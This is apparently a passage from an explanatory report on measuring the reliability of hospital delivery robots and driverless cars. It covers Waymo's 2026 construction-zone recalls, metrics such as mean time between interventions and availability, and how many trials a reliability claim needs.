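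The argument is convincing, because the label affects where people look for a solution. An engineer who classes a locked door as an edge case may collect more examples of locked doors. However many they collect, the robot won't be allowed into the pharmacy until somebody in the security office gives it a credential. Every trip between floors also involved the lifts that gave MultiCare so much trouble, and the hospital could have counted them before the first robot arrived.

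Guo and Shi's vision paper offers more argument than evidence. It has no intervention counts, and it also presents their own prototype wheelchair, designed to meet the requirements they propose. Part of their account comes from conversations with staff who worked with the Moxi robots at ChristianaCare, where a robot that lost track of its position could turn on the spot until engineers rescued it. But ChristianaCare employed associates to help its robots, a job a hospital wouldn't create if the robots rarely needed help.

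The line between a normal condition and an edge case is also less clear than they suggest. A lift without a robot interface is a normal condition, but a lift whose interface works every day and then drops commands after a software update is an edge case. A hospital that connects its lifts to its robots reduces the first problem but introduces a few cases of the second.

Some of the demands are social. When two porters with beds meet the robot at the junction on the lower corridor, one may raise a hand to mean "stop" or "go ahead", or to greet a colleague behind the robot. People can tell which with a glance, and they know a porter running with a bed has priority whatever the usual rule is.

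The hospital also keeps changing. Staff park equipment in new places and managers move departments, so a robot that depends on a detailed map gets worse unless someone keeps updating the map. These changes also make the log of past interventions less useful, because the causes it lists may no longer match current conditions. When a company expands, its robots' surroundings change even faster. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes driverless taxis that kept meeting unexpected situations as Waymo expanded to 15 US cities.

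### Closed lanes and police officers

Waymo's experience suggests that scale doesn't make these problems go away. In November 2026 it had 4,488 driverless vehicles, compared with nearly 100 Moxi robots in hospitals. By then it had spent most of the year trying to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones.

In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how its operation handled closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo explained the May entries in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. It said its software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

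Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. Because it owns them all, it could fix them with a software update instead of sending them to a garage. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also arranged for more remote assistance if a car entered a construction zone anyway. It therefore allowed for further failures and assigned people to deal with them. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

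Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo recorded 11 more incidents in closed lanes, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, which summarises the company's later filing. Three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, for example while someone clears debris ahead.

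California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesman called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo then stopped commercial freeway rides everywhere, though it continued testing with trained specialists behind the wheel. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 areas, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways*. On 19 November, it filed two recalls covering all 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy.

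Roadworks are a normal part of driving, so Guo and Shi's argument applies outside hospitals as well. But Waymo attributed the closed-lane incidents to unusual circumstances, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Both descriptions can be right. Construction zones are common, but cones, signs and nearby traffic can be arranged in a great many ways, and each arrangement that the software can't handle may be rare.

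It is harder to tell whether the June update worked. The April and May incidents that Waymo listed included 13 entries into construction zones, and there were 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn, but the two counts may not cover the same kinds of event. Neither comes with the number of closures the cars handled correctly. The service also grew in between. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* mentions an August expansion across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego. The update may have lowered the number of incidents per closure without lowering the total, but it clearly did not end the problem.

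The incidents also came in clusters, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May, and three each on 5 and 9 November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, so a remote assistance centre may have to help several at once. A hospital fleet would have the same problem if a contractor closed a corridor and every robot stopped at the barrier.

The other November recall concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision on 8 May. The most detailed account is AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an enthusiast site's summary of the filing. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car drove forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. A human driver would normally assume that the order still applied. The software had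 recognised the gesture correctly but did not keep the car stopped. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November.

In an earlier defect that looks similar, Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had switched off its red lights, as the company acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The regulator has since opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix failed. According to The Straits Times, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. The remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin may also have helped cause one of the later violations.

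Waymo responded to flooding by restricting where and when its cars could drive. On 20 April, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that, on the same day, it excluded times and places where fast roads were more likely to be flooded. Narrowing the operational design domain like this is quick and sensible, but passengers who want to travel in the rain still need a human driver.

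None of this shows that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. A car can be safer on average and still need a person's help in a situation that most drivers would find easy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and maintains that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told a television station that the data show the cars are safer, but that the cars often can't understand context.

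### What could shrink the tail

The 27-year estimate for the imagined fleet assumes that each fix removes only one cause, which is the weakest part of the heavy-tail argument. A better policy that has learned something general about doors or people might handle thousands of unfamiliar situations, so the tail could shrink quickly without anyone having to see each case first. Hogan is optimistic even about the slower method of fixing one cause at a time, and expects Waymo to solve its remaining problems "recall by recall".

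Yu and Qiu's results partly support the general-purpose models. Across the four tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 56 per cent of trials and the baseline in 34 per cent. Its advantage was largest in packing several objects, where it succeeded in 11 of 20 trials and the baseline in 2. But pretraining did not help every model. SmolVLA, another vision-language-action model, succeeded in only 32.5 per cent of trials, slightly below the baseline. π0.5 succeeded in 2 of 20 trials when instructed to put a pink block on a plate and remove the others, and no other policy did better.

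The experiment also provides little evidence about rare cases. Each policy had learned from 100 demonstrations of every task on the same arm, and Yu and Qiu varied the positions of the objects only within set limits. A test of rare cases would need situations that nobody had demonstrated. The low scores are only weak evidence against the models, because the arm was cheap and imprecise, and a better one would probably drop fewer things. The results do support the narrower claim that some pretrained models recover from their own mistakes more often than a policy without pretraining.

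A hospital may prevent more failures by changing the building than by improving the robot's policy. Suppose that 18 of the 20 delivery steps succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, while calling the lift and registering the right floor each succeed only 98 per cent of the time. About 5.7 per cent of trips then fail. If the hospital installs lifts that take commands over the network and report their floor, and this raises both steps to 99.9 per cent, failures fall to 2 per cent, a reduction of nearly two-thirds with the same robot policy.

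Experience suggests the same, though nobody has isolated the effect. Diligent's total of autonomous lift rides shows that lifts are not a permanent barrier, but ChristianaCare's robots often needed help even when connected to the lifts. Guo and Shi see the clearest success in services with fixed routes and destinations, such as self-driving wheelchairs that carry airport passengers along a prepared route. Amsterdam's Schiphol airport began a year-long trial of ten such wheelchairs in September 2024.

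They also point out that the supplier of such services has to map the site, define the stops, monitor the fleet and keep all of this up to date, so part of the work moves from rescuing robots to maintaining their surroundings. This may be a good exchange for a hospital, because it replaces some of the nurses' unplanned rescues with maintenance that technicians can schedule.

Preparation works best for planned changes. Waymo can add a scheduled lane closure to its maps, and a hospital can tell its robots that a corridor will close on Monday. It is much harder to prepare for a traffic break that the police decide on a minute beforehand. A fire alarm causes a similar problem in a hospital, because it typically takes the lifts out of ordinary service, even if the robot can normally control them. If the blood sample is urgent, someone will have to take it out of the drawer and carry it by the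 stairs.

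## Which numbers show how reliable a robot is?

If a fire alarm takes the lifts out of service and a porter carries the blood sample down the stairs, the laboratory may get the sample in time, but the robot has not finished its job. The hospital could record the trip as a success, a failure or an intervention, depending on what it measures. The choice of metric can also change which of two robots ranks as more reliable.

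### Success, retries and recovery

The task success rate is the number of tasks completed correctly divided by the number attempted. It measures how often the robot succeeds, but not how hard the tasks were or how much help it needed. Mir, Nishwa and Lee (2026), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, reviewed 17 studies of healthcare robots, three of them on hospital logistics. The logistics robots had very high rates of navigation without human help. But one team ran its trials in controlled corridors with obstacles in set places, and another in quarantine zones with few people. The studies did not systematically evaluate lifts or automatic doors, where MultiCare's nurses saw robots get stuck.

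A robot's success rate can fall from nearly 100 per cent to zero when the test changes. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, trained a vision-language-action model on a standard set of simulated tasks, where it succeeded 97.65 per cent of the time. The same model then failed all 68 industrial scenarios in a different simulator. The zero is less surprising given that Kim had fine-tuned the model only for the first simulator and that Kim's company built the second test. Still, a buyer who saw only the first figure would not have known that the model could fail so completely elsewhere.

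First-attempt success counts only the tasks that a robot completes without a retry, so it can hide a large difference in how well robots do when they can try again. *HyperSim* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a robot had to move an object such as a plug from a deep bin to a neighbouring one, with 20 trials per policy. A policy trained on simulated data and 35 human demonstrations succeeded in 15 trials at the first attempt and in 19 within three attempts. The same model trained on the 35 demonstrations alone succeeded in 14 trials at the first attempt and in 14 within three. A hospital needs both figures, because a retry that is harmless to a plug may break a glass tube.

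The recovery rate is the share of its failures that a robot corrects by itself. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured it in simulation, using 2,178 scenes that began where a policy had gone wrong. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 98.4 per cent of ordinary trials on a set of object-handling tasks, but in only 32.6 per cent of trials that began from a failure in those tasks. Policies did best when they only had to repeat a missed grasp, and worst when they had to clear away something that an earlier mistake had left in the way. On the largest set of tasks, none of the six policies tested ever recovered when they had to clear such an obstacle.

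Recovery was possible in every scene, so these rates leave out failures that no robot could repair. A hospital's figure should include those failures.

Liu and colleagues propose two further metrics. Recovery degradation is 1 − M_post/M_pre, where M_pre and M_post are performance before and after the failure. It gives the proportion of performance lost but not the starting level, so a fall from 90 to 40 per cent scores about the same as one from 15 to 6.7 per cent. Recovery consistency is 1 minus the standard deviation of the recovery rates across tasks. The two policies with the best consistency generally recovered from simple failures less often than the others, which is a reason to distrust the metric. A policy that never recovered would have a standard deviation of zero and therefore a perfect score.

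### Stops, repairs and availability

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is operating hours divided by the number of failures. It can differ a lot from mean time between interventions (MTBI). The Badalona robot's false fall alarms were failures, but it could carry on without help. If a maintenance team logs only broken parts and software crashes as failures, a robot stuck behind a linen trolley needs an intervention that isn't counted as a failure. Neither metric shows how long the robot was out of action.

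Time to restore service measures how long a robot stays stopped. Its mean is total downtime divided by the number of stoppages, and the clock should start when the robot stops, not when the helper arrives. Availability combines this duration with how often the robot stops. If scheduled time is lost only to stoppages, availability = MTBF / (MTBF + mean time to restore).

Early data on field robots show why both parts matter. *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) covered failures from 13 robots over two years and found an MTBF of 8 hours and availability below 50 per cent. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) extended the data to 15 robots over three years. The MTBF had tripled to 24 hours, but availability was still only 54 per cent. By the formula above, the mean time to restore would have been more than 8 hours in the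 first analysis and about 20 hours in the second, which suggests that the robots were failing less often but staying out of service longer each time.

That calculation treats the means as typical, which Carlson and colleagues warn against. Times between failures and repair times varied so widely that the means did not reliably predict future failures. The robots are also more than 20 years old, so the values are a poor guide to the reliability of a hospital robot in 2026.

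Averages of repair time can also leave out the worst cases. *DiMuRe* (2026), which tests a system for diagnosing and recovering from robot failures, includes episodes in which recovery failed in its mean recovery time. A hospital that left them out could lower its average by giving up on difficult recoveries. The paper also marks unmeasured values as missing instead of entering zero. If a hospital entered zero for rescues without a recorded time, its average would fall whenever staff failed to record one.

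### Two robots over 1,000 hours

Robot A stops often but briefly, for example when it loses its position and a remote operator has to mark it on a map. Robot B seldom stops, but each time a technician needs an hour to get it moving again. Each robot runs for 1,000 operating hours and makes 1,600 deliveries, which is about the pace of the Deaconess robots. Help arrives immediately, and the time spent helping is not counted in the operating hours.

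| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 100 | 20 |
| Length of each | 2 minutes | 60 minutes |
| MTBI | 10 hours | 50 hours |
| Availability | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| Total human time | 200 minutes | 1,200 minutes |
| Human time per delivery | 7.5 seconds | 45 seconds |

B has five times the MTBI of A, but A has better availability and needs a sixth as much human time. On these figures, most hospitals should prefer A.

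The preference for A assumes that help arrives at once. If each robot has to wait w minutes for a helper each time, A's downtime is 100(2 + w) minutes and B's is 20(60 + w), which are equal when w is 12.5. If porters usually take 15 minutes to arrive, B has better availability as well as a better MTBI. The same calculation works for human time if w is the minutes a nurse spends walking to the robot and getting back into her own work afterwards. Human minutes per task are misleading if they include only the time spent touching the robot or its controls.

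Suppose that A also took five samples to the wrong place and logged them as delivered, while B made no such mistake. The table would stay the same, but A's silent-failure rate would change. This rate is the number of undetected failures divided by the number of tasks attempted, which for A is 5 in 1,600, or about 0.3 per cent.

Nobody can get that number from the robot's own log alone, so somebody has to compare the log with another record. Spot checks are a weak substitute. If staff checked a random tenth of A's deliveries, they would have about a 59 per cent chance of missing all five errors, so a finding of no errors needs a confidence interval.

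To compare five lost samples with 1,000 extra minutes of work, the hospital has to weight harm by severity. The usual formula is H = Σ nᵢwᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of events of one kind and wᵢ is how bad each one is. If the hospital measures harm in minutes of staff time and would give up w minutes to prevent one lost sample, A's total is 200 + 5w and B's is 1,200. B is better if w is more than 200, which seems likely when the sample came from a patient in intensive care.

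B's long stoppages can also do harm. If ten of the 20 happened with a sample in the drawer, and an hour's delay spoiled each sample, ten patients would need their blood drawn again. That might make A the better robot again. However, the laboratory can see at once that a sample is late, but it may not notice a lost one until a doctor asks for the result.

A weighted sum makes people state how much each outcome matters to them, but the result is useful only if the weights are sound. It also lets many small gains offset one serious injury. Kim's test avoids this because it also requires a policy to cause no collisions, drop at most 3 per cent of objects and meet three other limits. A hospital could similarly decide that no amount of saved time makes up for some events, such as a robot pinning a patient against a wall.

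### How researchers measured long-running robots

STRANDS, a European research project, put mobile robots in a security company's offices and a care home for elderly people, where they did jobs such as checking fire doors and guiding visitors. Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016) used two metrics in *The STRANDS Project*. Total system lifetime is how long the system stays available for autonomous operation before it has an unrecoverable failure or needs expert help that it did not request. Autonomy percentage is the time the robot spent actively performing tasks divided by the time it was allowed to operate, usually office hours.

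Hawes and colleagues added the second metric, autonomy percentage, because a robot can easily achieve a long lifetime by doing nothing. In 2014, the longest lifetimes were nearly the same in the care home (7 days 3 hours) and the offices (6 days 19 hours), but the autonomy percentage was 39% in the care home and 18% in the offices. In 2015, after the team had made the software more robust, one robot ran for 28 days before its motors stopped responding to commands. Over all four deployments, the robots ran for a total of 104 days and completed 8,444 tasks. Hawes and colleagues acknowledge that neither metric measures how well the robots did those tasks.

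Sobi, a guide robot at Leibniz University Hannover, patrolled one floor of a building during office hours in a trial lasting 16 days, 12 of them working days. Stuede, Westermann and colleagues (2021) reported in *Sobi* that the robot covered 66.6 km and had an autonomy percentage of 69. The remaining 31 per cent was mainly charging, which took about two hours of each working day. A larger battery would have raised the percentage without improving the robot's ability to deal with a closed door.

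Supervisors had to step in four times without a request from Sobi. Two of these cases followed software errors that stopped the robot from returning to its charger. A third ended a loop in which programs kept restarting, and the fourth came after the robot failed to dock and then shut itself down. Sobi also requested help nine times, either for an operator to drive it out of trouble or to tell it where it was. The operator usually spent less than a minute on each request and solved the problem all nine times.

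Four CoBot robots at Carnegie Mellon University covered 1,006.1 km in the university's buildings over three years, with 1,279.5 hours of autonomous operation. The university's Robotics Institute announced that they had run errands and guided visitors "without human supervision". *The 1,000-km challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) uses the data to evaluate how accurately and robustly the robots tracked their own position.

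The CoBots operated "without supervision" but still needed help from people. They had no arms, and according to the institute's *CoBot Mobile Service Robots*, they asked people for help with tasks they couldn't do themselves. Stuede and colleagues note that the robots needed help to operate lifts and that supervisors had to handle charging between runs.

According to Hawes and colleagues, the CoBots covered their distance in 3,199 separate runs averaging 23 minutes each. The STRANDS robots covered only 116 km, but their runs averaged 58 hours. The CoBots therefore travelled almost nine times as far, while the STRANDS robots' average run lasted about 150 times as long. The two teams were trying to maximise different things, so neither ratio shows which robots were more reliable.

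### Does a nurse's push count?

When something pressed a STRANDS robot's bumper, a safety switch cut its drive, and the robot asked people nearby to push it clear. In the two 2015 deployments, 177 of these recoveries succeeded. They did not end a run, because the robot had asked for help and anyone on site could give it. The deployments had a combined lifetime of 1,499 hours over seven runs, an average of 214 hours per run. If each successful recovery took one push, people pushed a robot about once every eight and a half hours on average, counting nights.

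Three valid measures of Sobi's reliability in the same corridor give different figures. The robot's mean total system lifetime was 56.7 hours. It spent 71.2 hours away from its charger and had four unrequested interventions, so its mean time between interventions (MTBI) was 17.8 hours. Including its nine requests for help reduces the MTBI to 5.5 hours.

A hospital that wants to know how much work a robot makes for its staff has to count every time someone helps it, even when the robot asked for help, because the help takes staff time either way. There is a good argument for leaving requested help out, since a robot that detects its own problem and asks for a minute of someone's time is much better than one that someone finds with a flat battery. Recording whether the robot asked each time preserves that distinction while still counting all the help.

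Someone also has to decide when the robot needed help. Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, gives a mean time between failures (MTBF) of between 6 and 20 hours, depending on the criteria for a failure. A nurse with a patient to move may push aside a robot that might have moved by itself a minute later. In laboratory tests, researchers often use a time limit to decide. *Habilis-β* (2026), by Tommoro Robotics, counts an intervention whenever the robot exceeds the time limit for a task or an operator aborts the run. A longer limit would raise the same policy's mean time between interventions (MTBI).

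The company's results also show how much the choice of denominator matters. In a one-hour logistics test on a humanoid robot, its policy completed 124 tasks with a mean time between interventions (MTBI) of 137.4 seconds, and a rival policy completed 19 with an MTBI of 46.1 seconds. The rival needed three times as many interventions per hour, but about 20 times as many per completed task. Counting interventions per hour favors a slow robot because it has fewer chances to need help. Even the better policy needed help about every two minutes, and these are the developer's own measurements.

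A robot's autonomy rate can also differ depending on whether it is measured by time or distance. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), the robot navigated autonomously for over 90 per cent of the mission time and over 80 per cent of the distance. In most interventions, an operator drove it by hand for less than 20 seconds or less than five metres. For a hospital, deliveries are usually the best denominator, because patients and laboratories benefit from deliveries rather than the distance travelled.

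Even the term "intervention rate" has more than one meaning. Kim and colleagues define it as the average share of time steps in which an intervention is active, including when the robot has stopped itself or requested help. By this definition, robot A's rate is about a sixth of robot B's, but if interventions are counted per hour, it is five times as high. *MOSAIC* (2026), a field test of a mixed team of robots, uses a similar ratio called robot attention demand, IE/(IE + NT), where IE is the time people spend controlling and troubleshooting the robots and NT is the time the robots work alone. Unscheduled manual operation took only 8.45 per cent of the mission, but one robot was inactive for 31.8 per cent of it because of technical problems at the start. A low figure for manual control therefore needs to be reported with the robot's availability, since an inactive robot needs no manual control.

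A fleet average can also hide differences between robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) recorded 9,834 episodes across 96 robots, and some robots succeeded in most of their episodes while others failed in most of theirs. The paper also separated failed trials from system errors. If a hospital left system errors out of the total number of episodes, its success rate would rise, but a sample in a crashed robot's drawer would still be just as late.

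### California's disengagement counts

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report how far they had driven in autonomous mode and how often they had disengaged it. A disengagement counted if the technology failed or if the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. The press and the public could use these reports to calculate miles per disengagement and rank the companies.

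The Chinese company Baidu ranked first in the 2019 figures, with about 18,000 miles per disengagement, ahead of Waymo with about 13,200. But Baidu had only six disengagements in 108,300 miles, and three more would have put it behind Waymo, which had 110 in 1.45 million miles.

More seriously, each company decided which takeovers were needed for safety. A cautious driver who took over early might have prevented a collision, or might have interrupted a car that was about to brake anyway. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, replayed takeovers in a simulator to judge what would have happened without them. The method is reasonable, but its results depend on the simulator and on the company that runs it.

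The companies also drove in different places, and a mile on a quiet suburban road counted the same as a mile in the middle of San Francisco, so a company could improve its figure by choosing easier streets. A company that told its drivers to take over whenever they felt uneasy would look worse than one that told them to wait. Advice from a remote operator did not count if the car stayed in autonomous mode, and the reports covered testing but not commercial service.

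The disengagement count was still useful within one company, if its routes and rules stayed the same from year to year. A fall in disengagements caused by, say, failures to detect cyclists would have been some evidence that the company's cars were getting better at detecting them. The count could not reliably rank companies, because they shared a legal definition of disengagement but had no common way of applying it. Hospitals would have the same problem if they compared robots by MTBI and one hospital didn't count the times a nurse pushed its robot.

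### A minimum set for the blood-sample robot

The blood-sample robot needs a few figures that are hard to improve without improving the service. A hospital could calculate these each month, with the number of events behind every rate:

| Metric | How to calculate it | What it must include |
|---|---|---|
| Late share | Samples that arrive too late to use ÷ samples given to the robot | Samples that a person had to carry after a stoppage, and samples that never arrived |
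| Silent-failure rate | Undetected wrong, missing or incomplete deliveries ÷ deliveries attempted | Errors found later by the ward or the laboratory |
| Unaided success | Correct deliveries in time without an intervention ÷ deliveries requested | Requests that the robot refused or cancelled |
| Interventions per 100 deliveries | 100 × interventions ÷ deliveries attempted | Every push, restart and remote answer, whether or not the robot asked |
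| Human minutes per delivery | All time spent helping ÷ deliveries attempted | Walking to the robot and watching or escorting it |
| Time to restore | Median and longest time from stopping to working again | The wait for a helper |
| Availability | Time able to work ÷ scheduled time | Repairs, updates and unplanned charging |

Harmful events belong in a separate list that describes each one, because a hospital should have too few of them to calculate a meaningful rate.

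A hospital's maintenance logs may already contain much of this information. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) suggests using them to calculate mean time between failures (MTBF), time to repair, autonomous hours and the number of remote resets. The logs won't include unreported help, such as a porter freeing a wheel, so the hospital also needs an easy way for staff to record it, such as a button on the robot. To find silent failures, the hospital can compare the tubes the wards sent with those the laboratory received.

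The share of samples that arrive late matters most for patients, and an average delivery time can hide it. If 98 samples arrive in ten minutes and two take three hours, the mean is 13.4 minutes. The laboratory should set the time limit for each test, counted from when the nurse draws the blood. The hospital should also record when the nurse loads the robot, so that it doesn't attribute the delay to the robot when a tube sits on a desk for 40 minutes before loading.

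The share of late deliveries can mislead, even when it is zero, if staff choose what to send by robot. Nurses at Good Samaritan stopped trusting Moxi with blood, so it had no blood samples to deliver late. The hospital therefore also has to record how many of the eligible samples staff carry by hand or send through the pneumatic tube.

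## How much testing does a reliability claim need?

A month without a late sample is much weaker evidence of reliability if the robot carried 20 samples than if it carried 300, because each extra trial narrows the range of failure rates that could plausibly have produced the results. Showing that failures are rare takes hundreds of trials, sometimes far more than anyone can run. The estimated range is valid only if the trials resemble the robot's real work.

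### What 20 trials can show

A robot that delivers 18 of 20 samples correctly has succeeded 90 per cent of the time, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its long-run success rate runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. The method used to calculate this interval captures the true rate in at least 95 per cent of repeated tests. It assumes that trials are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability p. The chance of exactly k successes in n trials is then C(n,k)pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials succeed. The lower end of the interval is the p at which 18 or more successes would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the upper end is the p at which 18 or fewer would be equally rare.

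At the Deaconess pace of 23 deliveries a day, a robot at the lower end of the interval would fail about seven times a day, and one at the upper end about twice a week. With 180 successes in 200 trials, the interval would be about 85 to 94 per cent. Its width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so halving the width takes about four times as many trials.

If all 20 deliveries succeed, the observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could still be substantial. When each delivery fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the p that would produce such a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

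(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. This bound is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with n clean deliveries, not the best guess. For 20 clean deliveries it is 15 per cent (13.9 per cent without the approximation). *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the same 15 per cent figure for typos after 20 clean pages. For 300 clean deliveries the bound is 1 per cent.

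Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. But *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out that a count of zero depends on how thoroughly people checked for problems. If the hospital's checks catch only half of all wrong deliveries, 300 trips with no wrong deliveries detected support a bound of 2 per cent instead of 1.

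Combining several upper bounds on failure rates can make a robot look worse than the evidence warrants, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes. Suppose engineers test each of the 20 delivery steps 300 times without a failure. The upper bound on each step's failure rate is then 1 per cent, and if every step failed that often, 18 per cent of trips would fail. But all 20 steps are very unlikely to be as bad as their bounds. If the steps fail independently, the same tests support a bound of about 1 per cent for the whole trip.

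### Trial counts in three papers from 2026

Robot-learning papers often report success rates from 20 or 40 real trials. Dong and colleagues tested policies that move an object between bins, and Yu and Qiu compared four policies on a cheap tabletop arm. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (*Foresight*, 2026) tested a program that predicts when a robot is about to fail, so they needed failures as well as successes.

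| Paper | Real trials per policy and task | Real trials in total | Highest success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 20 | More than 400 | 19 of 20, within three attempts | 75% to 99.9% |
| Yu and Qiu | 20 | 320 | 19 of 20, moving a pen | 75% to 99.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 40 or 44 | 404 | 26 of 40, putting three items in a basket | 48% to 79% |

None of these tests could have shown that a policy succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Even a perfect score would have supported a claim of only about 86 per cent after 20 trials and 93 per cent after 40. Although the totals are large, they cover many policies and tasks, and one policy's successes do not show that another is reliable.

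Small tests can still reveal large differences. In Yu and Qiu's test, the best policy succeeded in 45 of 80 trials across the four tasks and the baseline in 27. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would arise less than 1 per cent of the time. But SmolVLA succeeded in only one fewer trial than the baseline, and Yu and Qiu acknowledge that the small number of trials may explain such a gap.

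The evidence that Dong and colleagues' simulated training data helps is weaker than it first appears. Their policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, while the same model trained only on human demonstrations succeeded in 14. By a standard test for small samples, equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 9 per cent of the time. Both policies faced the same 20 starting positions, which makes the comparison fairer, but even if their failures overlapped as much as possible, that figure would fall only to about 6 per cent.

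### Hours without an intervention

The same reasoning applies to mean time between interventions (MTBI). If interventions happen independently at a constant rate, and the MTBI is m hours, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−T/m). Setting this to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3m. To support an MTBI of at least 100 hours with 95 per cent confidence, a robot therefore has to run for about 300 hours without an intervention, or about three weeks at the Deaconess robots' 14 hours a day.

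Allowing one intervention during the test raises the required time to about 474 hours, and allowing two raises it to about 630. The hospital has to choose in advance how many interventions it will allow, because extending the test after each one gives an unreliable robot extra chances to pass.

A robot also has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. One with an MTBI of exactly 100 hours would get through 300 hours without an intervention only 5 per cent of the time. A robot would need an MTBI of about 433 hours for an even chance of passing, and about 2,850 hours for a 90 per cent chance. A robot can therefore fail the test and still meet the 100-hour claim, because the test may be too short to tell.

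### What breaks these formulas

The rule of three requires independent trials with two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook. Hospital robots can violate these conditions in several ways.

Failures may cluster. At 23 deliveries a day, 300 clean deliveries take 13 days. If most failures come from network outages or closed corridors that disrupt a whole day, the test is closer to 13 trials than 300. After 13 good days, up to 21 per cent of days could still be bad. Running 14 robots at once would complete 300 hours in about a day and a half, but the robots would share the same weather, staff and software, and the test might not include a weekend.

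Sites also differ. If a robot makes 270 clean trips in a single-floor clinic and 30 in a hospital with lifts, the pooled bound is 1 per cent, but the bound for the hospital alone is about 10 per cent.

Testers can also choose conditions that are too easy, deliberately or not. In one of Kim's simulated tests, a hand-written control program for a robot arm succeeded in all 68 scenarios, which by the rule of three suggests a failure rate of at most about 4 per cent. In another, a hand-written program for the same type of arm succeeded in only 33 per cent of 10,000 trials across a wide range of object weights, friction and other conditions, though both results are valid for the conditions tested. A hospital can largely avoid this problem by drawing test trips at random from its real delivery requests, including those at night and during busy rounds.

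Almost any robot can pass a reliability test if the testers are free to stop when the results look good. A robot that fails one trip in seven would have only about a 5 per cent chance of completing 20 trips fixed in advance without a failure. If the testers carry on until they see 20 successes in a row, they will eventually get them, after an average of about 146 trips. To avoid this problem, testers need to fix the length of the test beforehand and report every trial, or use a sequential test, whose stopping rules account for repeated looks at the results.

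Setting quotas for successes and failures can distort a success rate just as badly. Zhang and colleagues aimed to collect 50 of each for each of four simulated household tasks. This balance makes sense for training a failure detector, but they list the resulting 50 per cent as the policy's natural success rate on all four tasks.

Software updates change the robot during the test. If it has run for 250 hours without a failure and then gets a new navigation policy, the strict approach is to start counting again from zero. That discards useful evidence, since the wheels and drawer lock haven't changed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using all the available information when nobody has seen a failure. One simple way to do this is to count each old hour as a fraction w of a new one. If w is one half, the 250 old hours count as 125, and another 175 failure-free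 hours would make up the 300. But the choice of w is a judgement, and a company selling the update has an incentive to set it high.

### Driverless cars and the cost of rare events

Kalra and Paddock (2016) gave the classic statement of the problem in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, when they asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. Their benchmark was the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate at 95 per cent confidence. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles.

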